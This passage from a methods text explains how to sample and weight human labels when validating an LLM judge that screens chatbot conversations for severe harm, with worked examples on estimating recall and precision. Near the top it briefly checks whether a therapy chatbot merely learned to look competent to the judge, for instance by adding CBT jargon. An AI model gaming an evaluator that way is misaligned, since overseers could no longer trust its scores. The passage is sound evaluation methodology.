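Clinicians who did not know which version they were rating gave the chatbot an average score across the nine skills of 0.15 before training and 0.57 after, on a scale from 0 to 1. Huang and colleagues report that the chatbot also improved on the two dropped skills, and that adding CBT jargon to replies did not raise the judge's scores. Both results are evidence that the chatbot did not learn only to look competent. But the improvement on the dropped skills is hard to verify, because the practitioners agreed least on those skills.

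Rare harms can disappear from a measure in a similar way. Huang and colleagues average the judge's recall (90 percent) and F1 (0.55) only over categories with enough positive cases. These figures imply a precision of very roughly 40 percent, but they do not show how well the judge performs on the excluded categories.

Huang and colleagues could have kept guided discovery and asked more people to rate it. If we take 0.23 as the reliability of one practitioner's rating, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of about 0.54 for the average of four practitioners' ratings. That is the same as the average alpha for a single rating of the nine skills they kept.

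## Sampling design: which examples to label and how many raters to use

Human labels cost far more than a judge's labels, so a team has to choose which conversations people will read and how many people will read each one. Those choices determine which of the judge's errors the team can measure.

Suppose a chatbot has had 100,000 conversations, and 1 percent of them contain a severely harmful reply. A team can pay for 3,000 ratings to validate a screening judge with 90 percent recall and 95 percent specificity. The judge flags 5,850 conversations, of which 900 are severe. The other 100 severe conversations are among the 94,150 it doesn't flag.

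### The same budget spent in two ways

The team could have three raters label each of 1,000 random conversations. About 10 would be severe, and the judge would have missed about one of those. Alternatively, the team could use the judge's flags to build an enriched sample of 600 flagged and 400 unflagged conversations, which would contain about 92 severe ones. We assume for now that the majority vote of the three raters is always right.

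| | 1,000 random | 600 flagged, 400 unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Severe conversations the judge caught | 9 | 92 |
| Severe conversations the judge missed | 1 | 0.4 |
| Margin of error for precision (true value 15%) | 9 points | 3 points |
| Margin of error for prevalence (true value 1%) | 0.6 points | 0.3 points |
| Typical error in recall (true value 90%) | 10 points | 12 points |

The enriched sample needs weights because flagged conversations make up a much larger share of it than of real use. Each labelled conversation's weight is the number of conversations in its group, flagged or unflagged, divided by the number labelled from that group. A flagged conversation therefore stands for 5,850 / 600, or about 10 conversations, and an unflagged one for 94,150 / 400, or about 235. To estimate the total number of severe conversations, the team adds up the weights of those labelled severe.

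Without weights, the judge's measured recall would be over 99 percent and its specificity only 44 percent. Precision would still be correct, because it depends only on flagged conversations, which all have the same weight.

Enrichment improves the estimate of precision far more than the estimate of recall. The 400 unflagged conversations would include no severe ones about 65 percent of the time, and the estimated recall would then be 100 percent. If they included one, it would represent 235 missed severe conversations, and the estimate would fall to 900 / (900 + 235), or 79 percent. No possible estimate is close to the true 90 percent. The random sample is slightly better for estimating recall because it includes about 940 unflagged conversations instead of 400.

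*Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which searched police crash reports for harm to pregnant women and fetuses, had the same difficulty. It warns that a single chance observation can change a yearly rate severalfold when the rate is based on a handful of positives.

### Dividing the labels between groups

*Near Optimal Stratified Sampling* (2019) describes a common approach of taking more labels from groups where the labels vary more. If the team also accounts for the size of each group, the best division for estimating prevalence is about 410 flagged and 590 unflagged conversations. For recall, it is about 70 flagged and 930 unflagged, which is almost the same as a random sample, so a yes-or-no flag can't much reduce the number of labels needed to measure recall.

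Screening with a second judge can reduce the error in the estimate of the first judge's recall. Suppose the second judge has 80 percent recall and 95 percent specificity, and its errors are independent of the first judge's. It would flag about 4,780 of the conversations that the first judge left unflagged, including 80 of the 100 severe ones. The team could then label 200 conversations flagged by the first judge, 500 flagged only by the second and 300 flagged by neither. The typical error in the recall estimate would fall to about 6 percentage points.

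Labeling the 300 conversations that neither judge flagged is essential because the second judge may tend to miss the same cases as the first. Suppose it finds only 20 of the 100 cases the first judge missed. Without labels from the unflagged group, the first judge's recall would appear to be 900 / 920, or 98 percent. With those labels, the estimate is right on average, although any one sample could still be far off.

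A graded score can replace a second screen if missed cases tend to score just below the cut-off. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) divided paragraphs into ten groups by a model's score for whether they discussed wages, and took 60 from each. Over 1,000 repetitions, the spread of estimated recall was 0.014, compared with 0.034 under random sampling. The spread of estimated precision fell less, from 0.045 to 0.036, probably because paragraphs about wages rarely had low scores, which helped recall more. Severe harm that a judge fails to recognise at all could have a very low score.

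The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report the "accuracy" of their automated moderation but doesn't define the term. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) argue that it should mean precision and recall. For these reports, they recommend grouping posts by a classifier's score and sampling from each group, and they use a simulation to show that this reduces the number of labels needed to estimate recall. If the samples are weighted correctly, a poor classifier makes the labeling less efficient but doesn't bias the estimate.

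*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest samples content every day to estimate what share of views go to content that breaks its rules. An item's chance of selection rises with its views and its risk score. A small constant added to the score gives even items with the lowest scores some chance of selection.

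Unequal weights can make estimates less precise, and Dobi and colleagues track this loss with an effective sample size. It is about 450 for the 600 flagged and 400 unflagged conversations. On a question unrelated to the flags, such as how long conversations last, the 1,000 labels are therefore only about as informative as labels from 450 randomly sampled conversations.

Researchers may leave out weights when some would be very large. *Agile Modeling* (2023) grouped images by score but used no weights, partly because the weight for the lowest-scoring group would have been extremely large. Omitting the weights makes the results steadier, but the results then describe an artificial mix of images. A very large weight is a sign that the group needs more labels.

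### Reported, written and simulated cases

User reports are an easy source of severe cases, but they are not a random sample. Dobi and colleagues note that people under-report many harms and may not report content they were looking for. At Pinterest, the measured prevalence of violations was only weakly related to the number of confirmed reports. A user whose delusion a chatbot has endorsed may see nothing to report. A judge's recall on reported conversations could therefore be much higher than its recall on all severe ones.

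Clinicians can also write severe cases, or a language model can simulate them, which gives the team as many as it wants, including kinds that have not yet occurred. But recall on these cases depends on which kinds the clinicians or the model came up with. The danger may also be plainer than in real cases, which would make recall look too high, or the cases may be deliberately difficult, which would make it look too low.

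Weighting can sometimes correct for the use of generated cases. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) alters a model to make it more prone to failure and collects its responses. One batch of 1,024 responses contained 124 failures. Each failure is then weighted by how much more or less likely the original model was to write it than the altered model. But a batch can miss failures that the original model produces and the altered one rarely does. A case that a clinician invents can't be weighted this way, because nobody knows the probability needed to calculate the weight.

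Cases written for testing are better at revealing a judge's weakness than at ruling one out. If a judge misses 20 of 50 written cases about veiled suicidal thoughts, it clearly has a problem with them, but if it catches all 50, it may still miss cases that real users phrase differently. The team should therefore report recall on written cases separately from recall in real use.

If every case in a dataset is already labelled, later tests can use far fewer cases. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026) keeps every illicit transaction from a money-laundering dataset and only a weighted sample of the legitimate ones. A model's recall on the small set then equals its recall on the full set. A team with unlabelled conversations can't do this, because it doesn't know which ones are severe.

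### Two studies that sampled by a classifier's output

Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026), in *Towards More Granular Reasoning*, used GPT-4.1 to sort passages from online platforms' terms and conditions into legal categories. To check the results, one annotator read 60 passages that the model had assigned to a category and 15 that it had not. The annotator found a relevant category in 37 of the 60 and none of the 15, so the model's precision was 62 percent and its recall 100 percent.

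The researchers say that these figures describe only the sample, and that 15 passages are too few to infer much about recall. They are right to be cautious about recall, because up to about 20 percent of the passages without a category could still be relevant. They could have been less cautious about precision. If they chose the 60 passages at random from those with a category, 62 percent is a fair estimate of precision for the whole collection, with an interval from about 49 to 73 percent.

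In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan*, Xu, Zeng and Zhao (2026) tested eight versions of the planning text that an image generator uses. A judge scored how well each image matched its description, from 0 to 2. Four people then rated 168 images, seven for each combination of version and judge score, and the researchers weighted each image by the inverse of its chance of selection. After weighting, the judge's scores averaged 0.067 points below the human ones. Without the weights, the estimate of the judge's bias on one version would have been off by more than 0.38 points.

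The weights did not make up for having only 21 images per version. In a second round, two people rated images for 40 new prompts under four of the versions. The judge scored one version 0.38 points above another, but the human ratings differed by only 0.03. The first sample had been too small to reveal a bias of that size. The judge's kappa of 0.729 with the human majority also appears to have been calculated without these weights. If so, it measures agreement on a set with equal numbers of each judge score.

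### More items or more raters

The team could also label 3,000 conversations once instead of 1,000 conversations three times. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, prove that with a large enough budget, one label per item is best for finding out which of two yes-or-no classifiers is more accurate.

Label errors shrink the measured difference between two classifiers. If each label is right with probability *q*, the expected difference is 2*q* − 1 times the true one. A majority vote of three increases this by a factor of

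1 + 2*q*(1 − *q*),

which is never more than 1.5. But with three times as many items, random error falls by a factor of √3, or about 1.73. One label each is therefore the better use of the money. If raters are right 90 percent of the time, voting increases the measured difference by only 18 percent.

Dorner and Hardt say one label per item may not be best in some cases, such as when researchers need a classifier's exact error rate rather than a ranking. Measuring a judge on rare severe harm is one of those cases. The rater in the earlier example catches 90 percent of severe replies and wrongly flags 2 percent of the others. Measured against that rater's labels, a perfect judge's recall was only 31 percent, and labelling more conversations would just make that wrong figure more precise. A majority vote of three such raters with independent mistakes raised measured recall to 89 percent.

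The best number of raters also depends on what the judge is supposed to predict. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (*Forest vs Tree*, 2025) simulated comparisons between a model that answers as human raters do and a noisier version of it. When they scored the models against the most common label, one rater per item was usually best or close to it. When they compared the full distribution of answers, more than ten raters per item usually worked better. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that, for the same budget, collecting as many as 100 ratings per item can make comparisons more reproducible.

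For toxic comments, the best design for comparing distributions in *Forest vs Tree* used 1,000 ratings with 120 per comment, or about eight comments. Eight random conversations would almost never include a severe one, so these results don't mean that a safety team should label a few conversations 100 times each. The noisier model was also much worse than the other, so telling two similar judges apart would take more ratings.

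Two experiments outside safety favour spreading ratings over more items. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) tried to predict how panels would label emotions in conversations, and in all 15 tests, spreading the budget over more items beat concentrating it on fewer. In *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), a crowdsourced study of what parts of a neural network respond to, one or two raters per image gave the lowest error at most budgets.

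A budget should also cover enough different people. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, repeated such simulations while tracking who gave each label. In their toxicity data, the same raters had labelled comments in batches of 20. Once the simulation accounted for this, reliably comparing two models' accuracy took 2,500 ratings instead of 500. The study also reports recall, but averages it across labels, weighted by how common each one is, so a rare category hardly affects it.

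If 30 clinicians each label 100 of 1,000 conversations, their average strictness will vary about a third as much from panel to panel as it would if three clinicians each labeled all 1,000. The clinicians still need to label some of the same conversations, or the team can't tell a strict rater from one who happened to get worse conversations.

### Extra raters where the answer could change

For a yes-or-no label, the team needs a third rating only when the first two raters disagree, because otherwise a third can't change the majority. With raters like the one above, the first two would disagree on about 50 of the 1,000 conversations in the enriched sample. The team would get the same majority labels from about 2,050 ratings instead of 3,000, and could use the roughly 950 ratings saved to label about 460 more unflagged conversations.

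This approach saves fewer ratings when raters disagree more. In the VERA-MH validation, the first two of the three clinicians would have disagreed on about 17 percent of items, so it would have saved about 28 percent of the ratings. Researchers who use this approach should calculate rater agreement from the first two ratings only, because they collect a third only when the first two disagree.

Unflagged conversations need the most careful checking. If one rater calls a flagged conversation severe, the label has an 89 percent chance of being right, assuming the rater's mistakes are independent of the judge's. For an unflagged conversation, the chance is only 5 percent, because so few are severe. Even with three raters, the majority would wrongly call about 0.5 of the 400 unflagged conversations severe on average, compared with the 0.4 that really are. More than half of the judge's apparent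 misses would then be rater mistakes, each counting as 235 conversations.

Two more raters can prevent most wrong "severe" labels with few extra ratings. Suppose three raters read each of the 400 unflagged conversations, and the team adds two more whenever at least one of the three says "severe". That would happen about 24 times and take about 48 extra ratings. The expected number of wrong "severe" labels would fall from 0.5 to 0.03. The result is the same as if five raters had read every conversation, because a conversation that three raters call safe can't get a "severe" majority from five.

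*Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) varies the number of labels per image, collecting them until confidence in the answer is high enough. In simulations, this allowed about 23 to 50 percent more images to be labeled on the same budget. For severe harm, the confidence calculation should include whether the judge flagged the conversation. The method also assumes that there is a right answer, which a contested conversation may not have.

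### Rechecking only the positives

Many teams ask experts to review only what a judge has flagged. This is a sensible way to handle individual cases, but it can't measure recall because no one checks what the judge missed. Suppose clinicians review all 5,850 flagged conversations and correctly confirm 900 as severe. Their review corrects the false alarms, but the 100 severe conversations the judge missed still count as safe. If the team uses these labels as its reference, the judge's recall appears to be 100 percent (900 of 900) when it is actually 90 percent (900 of 1,000).

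A better judge can then score worse than the first. Suppose a new judge catches 870 of the 900 confirmed conversations and 80 of the 100 that the first judge missed. Its true recall is 95 percent, compared with 90 percent for the first judge. But its recall measured against the reviewed labels is 97 percent, compared with 100 percent for the first judge, and its 80 new catches count as false alarms.

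Weighting cannot correct this. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on safety models in drug discovery, gives three conditions under which weights can correct for selective checking. Every item must have some chance of being checked, and researchers must know that chance or be able to estimate it. Among items with the same recorded features, the chance must not depend on the true answer. The 400 unflagged conversations in the enriched sample meet these conditions because the team chose them at random. When experts see only flagged conversations, the others have no chance of being checked, so accounting for the missed cases requires outside evidence or further assumptions.

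Leaving out doubtful cases causes a similar error. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) looked for security flaws in 31,132 add-ons for AI agents and reported that 26.1 percent had one. That figure excluded 1,203 add-ons that the classifier had marked as uncertain. When the researchers reviewed 50 of these, 22 had real flaws. If the rest had flaws at the same rate, the true figure would be nearly 2 percentage points higher.

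Pinterest's system includes a partial recheck of this kind, in which experts review the positive labels that most affect the prevalence estimate when it changes suddenly. This can expose a false increase but can't find violations the labelling model missed, so Dobi and colleagues also estimate the model's recall and false-alarm rate on items drawn by the same random process as the main sample. A chatbot team could do the same by mixing randomly chosen unflagged conversations into the clinicians' review queue, without showing them which ones the judge had flagged.
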